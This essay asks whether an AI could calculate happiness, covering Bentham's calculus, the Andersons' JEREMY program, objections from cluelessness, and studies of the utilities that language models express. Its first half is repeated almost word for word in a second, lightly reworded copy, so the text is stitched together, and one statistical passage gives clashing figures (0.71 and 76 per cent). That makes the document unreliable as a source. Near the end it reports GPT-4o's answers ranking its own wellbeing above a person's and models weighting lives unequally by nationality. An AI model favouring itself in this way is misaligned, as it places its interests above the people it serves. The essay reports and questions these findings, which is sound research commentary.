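# Could an AI calculate happiness as well as a human, and what would a measure of happiness need to include?

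## The argument that a machine could calculate happiness

Moral philosophers have long tried to calculate happiness. Their attempts rest on the idea that pleasures and pains come in amounts, that someone can put at least rough numbers on them, and that adding up the numbers shows which of several actions would leave people happiest. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English jurist and philosopher, gave this idea its classic form at the end of the eighteenth century. In the 2000s the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote a program that performs a version of Bentham's calculation. They concluded that a machine could follow a happiness-maximising ethics at least as well as a human if it had the same data.

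In ordinary speech, "happiness" can mean feeling good or being satisfied with one's life as a whole. Bentham and the program's makers meant feeling good, so for them, making people happier means giving them more pleasure or less pain.

### Bentham's sum

Utilitarianism is the family of theories that judge conduct by its effect on happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, moralists before Bentham, including Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, had put forward several of its core ideas. Bentham made the theory systematic and secular, and used it to criticise law and government.

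Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789), defined the principle of utility as judging every action, private or governmental, by its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of those whose interest is in question. He also held that a community's interest is only the sum of its members' interests. If so, anyone who knew the members' interests could calculate the community's by adding them up.

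The fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* explains how to find the terms. Seven "circumstances" fix the value of a pleasure or a pain:

- intensity, or how strong it is;
- duration, or how long it lasts;
- certainty, or how likely it is to come about;
- propinquity, or how soon it comes;
- fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow it;
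- purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow it;
- extent, the number of people it reaches.

A night of heavy drinking is a pleasure of low purity, since a hangover tends to follow. Learning the piano may be a pleasure of high fecundity. Bentham noted that these two features strictly belong to the act, not the pleasure itself, so they count only when someone is judging what an act will lead to.

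The procedure then starts with someone whose interests the act most immediately affects. It assigns a value to each pleasure and pain that the act seems to produce, both at the outset and afterwards. The balance between the total pleasure and the total pain gives the good or bad tendency of the act for that person. The procedure repeats these steps for everyone else whose interests are at stake and adds the balances together.

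Bentham thought people should keep this procedure in view, and that their actual reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to it, but he did not expect them to go through it all before every moral judgement or every vote on a law. He also denied that the procedure was strange, since people already price a landed estate by how long they will hold it, how sure they are of getting it and how soon it will be theirs. But he conceded that nobody who prices an estate considers the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. This is a rather large concession, because we can judge little about a pleasure's value from how long it lasts and how likely it is until we know how strong it is.

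His manuscripts suggest that he knew this. Quinn, in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), argues that Bentham equated giving up calculation with giving up rationality, but recognised how indirect a legislator's access to other people's pleasures and pains must be. Those pleasures and pains also depend on beliefs and attitudes that people pick up from their society. In one manuscript that Quinn quotes, Bentham wrote that money, unlike pleasure, divides into parts that can be counted. In another, he proposed using money as the measure anyway, even for pleasures that money does not cause, because he thought no other measure was available.

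### JEREMY

Anderson, Anderson and Armen set out to program hedonistic act utilitarianism, which treats pleasure as the only thing good in itself and evaluates each particular act by its likely consequences. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they define an action as right when, of all the actions open to the agent, it is likely to result in the greatest net pleasure (total pleasure minus total displeasure), taking everyone it affects equally into account. If two actions tie for the greatest net pleasure, both are right. They started with this theory because it was the one that clearly tried to make ethics computable, and they credit Bentham with the phrase "moral arithmetic" for what it involves.

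The Andersons' wider project was machine ethics, which aims at machines that behave acceptably towards the people they deal with. The practical worry was robots that act without supervision. Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* (2010) gives the example of machines designed to assist the elderly, which may face ethical dilemmas even in everyday situations. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), a discussion between the Andersons and the philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, Michael Anderson recalled that at the turn of the century most people considered such a project science fiction. Part of its original purpose was to give evidence that one can represent ethics in a machine and compute with it. Others also drew on utilitarianism. The contents list that AAAI (2005), a learned society for artificial intelligence, issued for its symposium on machine ethics includes a "Utilibot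 Project", a proposal for a mobile robot based on utilitarian principles.

The resulting program, JEREMY, shares Bentham's first name. The user enters a description of an action and the name of one person it would affect. The user then estimates how that person would feel (very pleasurable, somewhat pleasurable, neither, somewhat displeasurable or very displeasurable) and how likely that feeling is (very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely). The user repeats this for each person and each action under consideration.

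JEREMY then turns the words into numbers. The five amounts become 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each person the program multiplies amount by likelihood, and for each action it adds up the results:

net pleasure of an action = the sum, over everyone affected, of (amount × likelihood)

Finally it displays the action with the highest total, or all of them if there is a tie.

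Suppose that someone must choose between throwing a loud party, which Ann would love and Ben might rather avoid (action A), and giving a quiet dinner that both would probably enjoy in a milder way (action B). The entries might look like this:

| | Ann | Ben | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | very pleasurable, very likely: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | somewhat displeasurable, somewhat likely: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
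| Action B | somewhat pleasurable, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | somewhat pleasurable, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

JEREMY would recommend the dinner because it has the bigger total, even though the party offers the largest single pleasure. Its calculation does not include fairness to Ben.

The scheme is coarse. One person's contribution can take only thirteen values, from −1.6 to 1.6. The form also takes only one estimate per person, so a user who expects Ben to be bored for an hour at the party and then enjoy an hour of good conversation has to combine the two into a single phrase before the program calculates anything.

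It is also a good deal thinner than Bentham's procedure. Intensity, certainty and extent survive, the last because the program adds up across people. Propinquity, fecundity and purity have no place of their own, and neither does duration. The Andersons put duration back in 2007, when they gave a fuller formula:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Here Σ means "add up over every affected individual". Intensity runs from 2 down to −2 as before, and duration might be a number of days. Adding the missing duration term can change the result. If Ann's delight in the party would last two days, and every other feeling in the example would last one, then the party scores (2 × 2 × 0.8) − 0.5 = 2.7 and the dinner still scores 1.3, so the recommendation changes from the dinner to the party.

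### From the program to the argument

JEREMY on its own shows only that someone can write the sum down as code, which is perhaps not very surprising. The Andersons and Armen drew a stronger conclusion. With some steps filled in from their 2007 restatement, the argument runs:

1. To follow hedonistic act utilitarianism, an agent has to work out the likely net pleasure of each available action and pick the action with the highest total.
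2. Human beings tend not to do this arithmetic strictly. They guess which action would come out best, and sometimes they guess wrong. A machine can do the arithmetic exactly.
3. Human beings tend to favour themselves and those close to them. A designer can build a machine that is impartial.
4. Human beings tend to overlook some of the actions open to them. A designer can build a machine that considers them all.
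5. The machine has the same data that a human being would need in order to follow the theory.
6. So a machine can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a human being, and perhaps better.

The claim is about following a theory, and it leaves open whether the theory is true. The Andersons thought the theory was not the whole of ethics and went on to work with several duties instead of one. The claim also concerns what Anderson and colleagues call an "ideal version" of a system such as JEREMY. The actual program does little beyond the arithmetic. It gives Ann and Ben equal weight, but the user decides whose names to enter, and it compares only the actions the user enters. The 2007 restatement described an improved adviser that would prompt its user to think of further actions and people. It also added speed to the machine's advantages, since a president or the head of a large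 corporation may affect so many people that the sum would take a person a very long time.

Strictness, impartiality and thoroughness are all open to challenge, but if a machine has all three, they support the "perhaps better" part of the conclusion. The "at least as well" part needs hardly more than premise 5 and an ability to add. If a person and a machine hold the same list of amounts and likelihoods, and the machine adds correctly, it cannot do worse than the person at finding the largest total. In the same way, a pocket calculator can total a restaurant bill at least as well as a waiter, given the prices. But nearly everything that makes happiness hard to deal with lies in working out the amounts and likelihoods, which this argument takes as given.

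If the user had thought Ben's displeasure at the party "not very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", Ben's entry under action A would be −0.2 instead of −0.5, the party would score 1.4, and JEREMY would recommend the party over the dinner. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Which recommendation is correct depends on Ben, and JEREMY has no information about him beyond what the user typed.

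The argument's conclusion depends on what "the same data" means. It could mean the same estimates, so that both the person and the machine start from "Ann, very pleasurable, very likely". The argument is then sound, but it is only about addition. "The same data" could also mean the same evidence, such as what Ann has said about parties, how she looked at the last one and what people like her tend to enjoy. The conclusion would then be far more interesting, because it would mean that a machine can judge from evidence how people will feel as well as a person can. But nothing in the argument supports that conclusion. Strict arithmetic does not help anyone tell whether Ann likes parties, and JEREMY does not test whether a machine could tell, because a person supplies every estimate.

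The Andersons plainly intended the first reading. Anderson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting the necessary information among their reasons for building machines that advise before machines that act, since an adviser can prompt people to supply the data. They regard gathering this information as a problem for artificial intelligence in general, separate from computing the right action once the information is available. In *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) accept that the theory would probably need some sort of scale for the intensity and duration of each person's pleasure, and they observe that a human would need this information too.

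That last point is fair, since a person who has no idea how Ben will feel cannot follow the theory either. The person and the machine need the same information, but the person giving the party can get it by asking Ben or remembering how early he left last time. JEREMY can do neither, and it matches the person only because the person has already gathered the information for both of them.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons by ethicists more friendly to utilitarianism than they are, gives some reason to think people can supply such numbers. When a doctor asks a patient to rate a pain from 1 to 10, the patient finds the question unwelcome and rather baffling, but usually gives a number, or at least a range such as "between 4 and 6". The paper suggests that our reluctance to put numbers on moral values may be of the same kind and no more serious. I think the comparison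 helps less than it seems to, because the patient is rating his or her own present pain, while JEREMY's user has to rate feelings that other people have not had yet.

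## The argument that a machine could calculate happiness

Calculating happiness is an old project in moral philosophy. It assumes that pleasures and pains come in amounts, that someone can put at least rough numbers on those amounts, and that adding up the numbers shows which of several actions would leave people happiest. The English jurist and philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the project its classic form at the end of the eighteenth century. In the 2000s, the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote a program that performs a version of Bentham's calculation. They concluded that a machine could follow a happiness-maximising ethics at least as well as a human with the same data.

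In ordinary speech, "happiness" can mean feeling good or being satisfied with one's life as a whole. Bentham and the program's makers used it in the first sense, so for them, making people happier means giving them more pleasure or less pain.

### Bentham's sum

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, moralists before Bentham, including Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, had already put forward several core ideas of utilitarianism, the family of theories that judge conduct by its effect on happiness. Bentham made the theory systematic and secular, and used it to criticise law and government.

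In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed 1780, published 1789), Bentham defined the principle of utility as the principle that approves or disapproves of every action, private or governmental, according to its tendency to increase or diminish the happiness of those whose interest is in question. He also held that a community's interest is only the sum of its members' interests. If so, anyone who knew the members' interests could calculate the community's by adding them up.

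The fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* explains how to find the terms. Seven "circumstances" fix the value of a pleasure or a pain:

- intensity, or how strong it is;
- duration, or how long it lasts;
- certainty, or how likely it is to come about;
- propinquity, or how soon it comes;
- fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow it;
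- purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow it;
- extent, the number of people it reaches.

A night of heavy drinking is a pleasure of low purity, since a hangover tends to follow. Learning the piano may be a pleasure of high fecundity. Bentham said that these two features strictly belong to the act, not the pleasure, so they count only when someone is judging what an act will lead to.

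Whoever is calculating then starts with one person whose interests the act most immediately affects, and puts a value on each pleasure and each pain that the act seems to produce, both at the outset and afterwards. Subtracting the total pain from the total pleasure gives the good or bad tendency of the act for that person. The same steps are repeated for everyone else whose interests are at stake, and the balances are added together.

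Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement or act of legislation. He thought people should keep it in view, and that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the procedure. He also denied that he was proposing anything strange, since people already price a landed estate by how long they will hold it, how sure they are of getting it and how soon it will be theirs. But he conceded that nobody who prices an estate considers the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. This is a rather large concession, because we can judge little about a pleasure's value from its length and likelihood until we know how strong it is.

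Quinn, in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), argues that for Bentham, giving up calculation meant giving up rationality, yet Bentham recognised how indirect a legislator's access to other people's pleasures and pains must be. Those pleasures and pains also depend on beliefs and attitudes that people pick up from the society around them. In one manuscript that Quinn quotes, Bentham says that pleasure, unlike money, does not divide into parts that can be counted. In another, he proposed using money as the measure anyway, even for pleasures that money does not cause, because he thought they had no other measure.

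### JEREMY

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) set out to program hedonistic act utilitarianism. The theory is "hedonistic" because it holds that only pleasure is good in itself, and it is an "act" theory because it judges particular acts one at a time. As they define it, an action is right when, of all the actions open to the agent, it is likely to result in the greatest net pleasure (total pleasure minus total displeasure), taking everyone it affects equally into account. If two actions tie for first place, both are right. They began with this theory because it was the one clearly meant to make ethics computable, and they credit Bentham with calling what it involves "moral arithmetic".

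The Andersons' wider project was machine ethics, which aims at machines that behave acceptably towards the people they deal with. The practical concern was robots that make their own decisions. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) gives the example of machines for assisting the elderly, which may face ethical dilemmas even in everyday situations. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), a discussion between the Andersons and the philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, Michael Anderson recalled that the prevailing view at the turn of the century was that such a project was science fiction. Part of its original purpose was to give evidence that a machine can represent ethics and compute with it. Others also turned to utilitarianism. The contents list for a symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI (2005), a learned society for artificial intelligence, also includes a "Utilibot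 Project", about a mobile robot based on utilitarianism.

The resulting program, JEREMY, shares Bentham's first name. The user enters a description of an action and the name of one person it would affect. The user then estimates how that person would feel, choosing among very pleasurable, somewhat pleasurable, neither, somewhat displeasurable and very displeasurable, and whether that feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for each person and each action under consideration.

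JEREMY then turns the words into numbers. The five amounts become 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each person the program multiplies amount by likelihood, and for each action it adds up the results:

net pleasure of an action = the sum, over everyone affected, of (amount × likelihood)

Finally it displays the action with the highest total, or all of them if there is a tie.

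Suppose that someone must choose between throwing a loud party, which Ann would love and Ben might rather avoid (action A), and giving a quiet dinner that both might enjoy in a milder way (action B). The entries could look like this:

| | Ann | Ben | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | very pleasurable, very likely: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | somewhat displeasurable, somewhat likely: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
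| Action B | somewhat pleasurable, very likely: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | somewhat pleasurable, somewhat likely: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

JEREMY would output the dinner because it has the bigger total, even though the party offers the largest single pleasure. Fairness to Ben is not part of the calculation.

The scheme is coarse. One person's contribution can take only thirteen values, from −1.6 to 1.6. The form also takes only one estimate for each person, so a user who expects Ben to be bored for an hour at the party and then have an hour of good conversation must summarize both in a single phrase.

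It is also a good deal thinner than Bentham's procedure. Intensity, certainty and extent survive, the last because the program adds up across people. Propinquity, fecundity and purity have no place of their own, and neither does duration. The Andersons put duration back in 2007, when they gave a fuller formula:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Σ means "add up over every affected individual". Intensity runs from 2 down to −2 as before, and duration might be a number of days. Including duration can change the result. If Ann's delight in the party would last two days and every other feeling in the example would last one, the party scores (2 × 2 × 0.8) − 0.5 = 2.7 and the dinner still scores 1.3, so the recommendation changes from the dinner to the party.

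### From the program to the argument

JEREMY on its own shows only that someone can write the sum down as code, which is perhaps not very surprising. The Andersons and Armen drew a stronger conclusion. With some steps filled in from the 2007 restatement, the argument runs:

1. To follow hedonistic act utilitarianism, an agent has to work out the likely net pleasure of each available action and pick the action with the highest total.
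2. Human beings tend not to do this arithmetic strictly. They guess which action would come out best, and sometimes they guess wrong. A machine can do the arithmetic exactly.
3. Human beings tend to favour themselves and those close to them. A designer can build a machine that is impartial.
4. Human beings tend to overlook some of the actions open to them. A designer can build a machine that considers them all.
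5. The machine has the same data that a human being would need in order to follow the theory.
6. So a machine can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a human being, and perhaps better.

The claim is about following a theory and leaves open whether the theory is true. The Andersons themselves came to prefer an ethics of several duties. The claim is also about what Anderson and colleagues call an "ideal version" of a system such as JEREMY. The actual program does little more than the arithmetic. It gives Ann and Ben equal weight once their names are entered, but the user decides whose names to enter, and the program compares only the actions the user enters. The 2007 restatement describes a hypothetical adviser that would prompt its user to think of further actions and of everyone they affect. It also adds speed to the machine's advantages, since a president or the head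 of a large corporation may affect so many people that the sum would take a person a very long time.

Strictness, impartiality and thoroughness are all open to challenge, but if a machine has all three, they support the claim that it could calculate happiness "perhaps better" than a person. The more modest claim, "at least as well", needs little more than premise 5 and an ability to add. If a person and a machine have the same list of amounts and likelihoods, and the machine adds correctly, it will do at least as well as the person at finding the largest total. In the same way, a pocket calculator can total a restaurant bill at least as well as a waiter, given the prices. But nearly all the difficulty of dealing with happiness lies in working out the amounts and likelihoods on the list.

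The choice between the party and the dinner depends on the user's estimate of Ben's displeasure. If the user had thought Ben's displeasure at the party "not very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", Ben's entry under action A would be −0.2 instead of −0.5, and the party would score 1.4, more than the dinner. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Which recommendation is correct depends on how Ben would feel, and JEREMY has no information about Ben beyond what the user typed.

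What the argument shows depends on the meaning of "the same data". It could mean the same estimates, so that both the person and the machine start from "Ann, very pleasurable, very likely". On that reading the argument is sound, but it is only about addition. "The same data" could also mean the same evidence, such as what Ann has said about parties, how she looked at the last one and what people like her tend to enjoy. The conclusion would then be that a machine can judge from evidence how people will feel as well as a person can. That would be far more interesting, but nothing in the argument supports it. Strict arithmetic does not help anyone tell whether Ann likes parties, and JEREMY does not test whether a machine can judge this, because a human supplies every estimate.

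Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, accept that the theory would probably need some sort of scale for the intensity and duration of each person's pleasure, and they note that a human being would need this information too. Anderson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting the needed data among their reasons for building advisers before machines that act, since an adviser can prompt people to supply it. They treat gathering such information as a problem for artificial intelligence in general, separate from computing the right action once the information is available.

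It is true that a person who has no idea how Ben will feel cannot follow the theory either. But the person giving the party can ask Ben, or remember how early he left last time. JEREMY can do neither, so it matches the person only because the person has already worked out how Ben will feel for both of them.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons by ethicists friendlier to utilitarianism than they are, suggests that our reluctance to put numbers on moral values may be no more serious than a patient's reluctance to rate a pain from 1 to 10. The patient finds the doctor's question unwelcome and rather baffling, but usually gives a number, or at least a range such as "between 4 and 6". The comparison is limited, however, because the patient is rating a pain that he or she is having now, while JEREMY's user has to rate feelings that other people have not had yet.

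The same reply defends a utilitarian future for machines, arguing that an artificial agent may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means finding an action that is good enough and not necessarily the best. In choosing, the agent also counts the resources used to gather information and do the calculation. This is a sensible amendment for an agent that has to collect its own data, because interviewing Ben about dinner parties takes up his time.

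An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites the Andersons' work and asserts that a machine's computation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be. The article leaves out the Andersons' condition about data, which makes the claim much bolder, and JEREMY is no evidence for it. Similar programs still appear. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (2024) describes a simulated society of autonomous agents and compares Bentham's utilitarianism with altruism and egoism as rules for their decisions. In a simulation, though, the programmers can stipulate what each agent gains or loses, which nobody can do for Ben's feelings.

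### Calculating, estimating and maximising

Much of the trouble comes from the word "calculate", which in this debate covers three different tasks.

Calculating, in the narrow sense, is combining numbers that someone has already supplied into a total or a ranking, such as adding 1.6 and −0.5 to get 1.1 and then ranking 1.3 above it. Estimating is working out from evidence how happy someone is or will be, as the user does in deciding that Ann would find the party very pleasurable and that Ben might not. Maximising is choosing actions because they score highest on the measure, such as cancelling the party and cooking the dinner because the dinner scores 0.2 higher.

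JEREMY does the calculation, but its user makes the estimates and decides whether to act on the result, since the program only displays the winning action. The Andersons and Armen had pragmatic reasons for stopping at advice. They thought that the public would accept an adviser more readily than a machine that acts on its own, and that an adviser could hand difficult decisions back to a human where ethicists disagree. But their long-term goal was a machine that follows ethical principles itself. To follow hedonistic act utilitarianism fully, a machine would have to find out how people will feel, add it up and act on the answer. The argument is about following the theory, but almost all of its support comes from the adding up.

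Being good at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee being good at another. Many people who read their friends' moods well are bad at addition. Mistakes are also found differently. Anyone can check JEREMY's addition with a pencil, but to check the estimate for Ben, someone would have to learn how he really felt at the party and then decide whether that was a −1 or a −2.

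## Whether strict arithmetic, impartiality and thoroughness favour the machine

The Andersons and Armen credited the machine with strict arithmetic, impartiality and thoroughness. A machine could have any of these qualities, but each is a smaller advantage than it first appears.

### Exact sums of rough estimates

Computers rarely make mistakes in addition, but an exact sum of rough numbers is still rough, and JEREMY's numbers are very rough. Its upper options are only 0.8 ("very likely") and 0.5, so a user who picks the nearest phrase will choose "very likely" for any probability above about 0.65. Suppose Ann's real chance of loving the party is 0.95. Her entry should then be 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 instead of 1.6, which raises the party's score from 1.1 to 1.4, above the dinner's 1.3. Rounding that one answer to the nearest phrase has changed the recommendation.

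Multiplication can make such errors worse. The fuller formula multiplies intensity, duration and probability, so an error in one factor is multiplied by the other two. If Ann's delight would last two days with a probability of 0.8, an error of one point in its intensity changes the total by 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is more than the dinner's whole score. A user who overestimates all three factors by 10 per cent gets a product about 33 per cent too high, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33.

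Errors in the machine's inputs tend to cancel across many people if they are independent, which is a partial defence of the machine. If a party has a hundred guests and each guest's entry is off by about 0.5 in a random direction, the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of guests. The total is then off by about 0.5 × √100 = 5, which may not matter much if the total is 80. But if the user overestimates how much everyone enjoys loud parties by 0.2, the errors add up and the total is 20 too high. Shared errors like this are likely when one person or one AI system supplies all the estimates.

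A person with the same rough estimates faces the same problem and may also add them up wrong, so the machine keeps a small advantage. It would make better use of its speed by repeating the sum thousands of times with slightly different inputs and reporting how often the winner changes. The host would then learn that the choice depends on guesses about Ann and Ben, which is more useful to know than the dinner's score of 1.3.

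### Considering every action

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. If someone has ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible sequences. A computer that evaluated a million sequences per second would finish in just under three hours. With twenty steps, it would need about three million years. Evaluating even one sequence also requires estimating the feelings of everyone it affects.

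A short blog post, *Utilitarianism and computability*, describes maximising happiness as a planning problem of this kind, in which the plan must also be ready in time to be useful. It adds that billions of other people are also planning and may interfere with each other. A complete calculation would have to choose everyone's actions together, which the post calls absurd.

So a machine has to prune, discarding most sequences without evaluating them. It then overlooks some actions, as people were criticised for doing, though it may well overlook fewer. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, replies to the worry that a happiness-maximising machine would have to be nearly omniscient. He points out that the machine only needs to do as well as people, who are far from omniscient, and that it could use rules of thumb as they do, such as judging actions only by their benefits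 to the local community. This is a fair answer to the claim that a machine could not follow the theory at all, but a machine that considers only the local community is not thorough and is hard to call impartial.

Comparing more options also tends to inflate the estimate for the one chosen. Suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate contains a random error. The machine picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest upward error. With ten options, that estimate is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high (a standard deviation is the typical size of an error). With a thousand, it is about 3.2 standard deviations too high. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the least reliable are the most likely to come first by luck.

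### Consequences nobody can foresee

Even a machine with a complete list of actions would need to know what each leads to. The philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody knows this, and that the problem undermines consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. The MIT class handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the argument. Actions that affect which people come to exist plausibly have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most morally significant actions are of this kind, and a very large number of seemingly trivial actions help cause them. The consequences that anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

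For example, a couple who stay late at the party might conceive a different child from the one they would have conceived after the dinner. That child may have descendants for centuries, and all their pleasures and pains belong in the party's total. JEREMY's score of 1.1 covers only Ann and Ben on one evening. A faster computer would help little, because it would still lack the necessary information.

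The usual reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. If the different child is as likely to raise the world's total happiness by a million units as to lower it by a million, the expected contribution is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0, so the host can consider only Ann and Ben. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that we cannot independently defend the principle of indifference behind this reply, but argues that all practical rationality depends on it, so consequentialists are no worse off than anyone else. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, similarly argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world.

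Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts the cancelling reply for simple cases like the party, but not for harder ones where we have specific reasons to suspect that an act has systematic indirect effects. A programme that prevents child deaths might change family size, schooling and pollution for generations. Some of those changes may be good and others bad, and we cannot just assume that they cancel. A machine could probably list more of them than a person could, but it would still have to put numbers on them, and nobody could check those numbers for a very long time.

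*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistical theory to argue, more optimistically, that we have good reason to expect certain patterns of action to turn out better on the whole, even if we cannot trace the effects of any single act. These replies may well save consequentialism, but they give the machine little advantage over a human, because if distant effects cancel out, they do so whoever makes the decision.

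### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives the standard statement of "objective" consequentialism, that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. Nobody could apply this directly, since it covers consequences perhaps until the end of history. In a talk with the same title, Hájek also argues that on one reading the statement makes no sense, and on another it relies on a startling assumption about counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently). The Andersons' definition is less demanding because it covers only likely consequences.

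Both are standards of rightness, or criteria for what makes an act right. A decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do, and a good one need not mention the standard. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post that borrows Lenman's title, argues for a related point, that the question of what fundamentally matters comes before whether we can reliably track it.

A utilitarian has good reasons to advise against constant calculation. Someone who works out the effect on total happiness before keeping each promise will spend a lot of time on it and will probably make mistakes in her own favour. People will soon stop relying on her promises. These effects lower happiness, so even by the utilitarian standard it may be better for her just to keep her promises. Bentham took much the same view of his own procedure.

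This is a problem for the Andersons' first premise, that following the theory means doing the sum. If an agent can follow the theory by sticking to good habits and rules, being better at the sum is less of an advantage.

Some of the reasons against calculating are weaker for a machine, which is fast and may have no interests of its own to favour. But the point about promises still applies, because a patient can't depend on a robot that agrees to bring her medicine at eight and then leaves whenever a neighbour's need scores 0.1 higher. Its designers might do better to use a computer to calculate in advance which rules tend to leave people happiest, and then have the robot follow those rules.

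### Equal weights in a program and in a trained model

JEREMY weighs Ann and Ben equally because its formula adds their entries with no extra multiplier for either, as anyone who reads the code can confirm. Large language models, which are trained on text to produce text, contain no such formula. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and researchers have to infer from its answers how much weight it gives a person in Lagos compared with one in Ohio.

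Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. Each question presented two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put the questions in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome a utility, which in this context is just a score that summarises the model's choices. The score varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

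P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the function that converts a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve into a probability. If the two averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the fraction is about 0.71 and the model should pick x about 76 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the scores that best match the recorded choices.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues described different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

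utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

They could then work out how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, then ten American lives equal one Japanese life, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. They reported roughly this ratio for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. American lives were also valued well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later exercise with a similar method, Arctotherium cites a ratio of roughly 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives from the original study.

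In another experiment comparing the wellbeing of individuals, GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This is evidence against the view that machines don't favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar tendency in a word-association task that used "GPT" for the self, "Gemini" for the other, and good or bad words such as "love" and "hate". The result held when the researchers reworded the instructions and when they used adjectives such as "accurate" and "inaccurate" instead. But associating good words with one's own name is very different from giving oneself extra weight when other people's happiness is at stake.

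The figures about lives need similar caution. GPT-4o was answering with one letter which state of the world it would prefer, not deciding whom to rescue, and the question could be read as asking which news is more welcome. When one commenter reran the experiment with options that also stated who would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The curve also magnifies small errors. When a is 1, a shift of only 0.7 in b doubles the exchange rate.

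The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, which tested five models on 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions. Each model answered every question in five settings: as a standalone question, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings (1 would mean identical rankings). Saving lives, for instance, stayed above receiving money. The exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The ranking of lives from different regions was also among the least stable results.

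In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death. It did this for six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, for two in the video-blog setting, and for none in the other three settings.

Asking each question with the options in both orders can still mislead researchers. A model that always answers "A" will seem exactly indifferent, and therefore impartial, once the two orders are averaged. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) addresses this problem, and excluded one model from a comparison because it always chose the same position. It also tested eight other models on 18 dilemmas in two languages and found that translation alone reversed two to six of each model's choices.

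The matter remains unsettled for newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and others, but it does not compare the value of lives. It ranks countries by how strongly a model's answers express trust in them and support for their growing influence.

On this evidence, the ten-to-one ratio is not a reliable estimate of how GPT-4o would treat people. But the evidence shows that being a machine doesn't make a trained model weigh people equally, and that the weight it gives them can depend on what it is writing.

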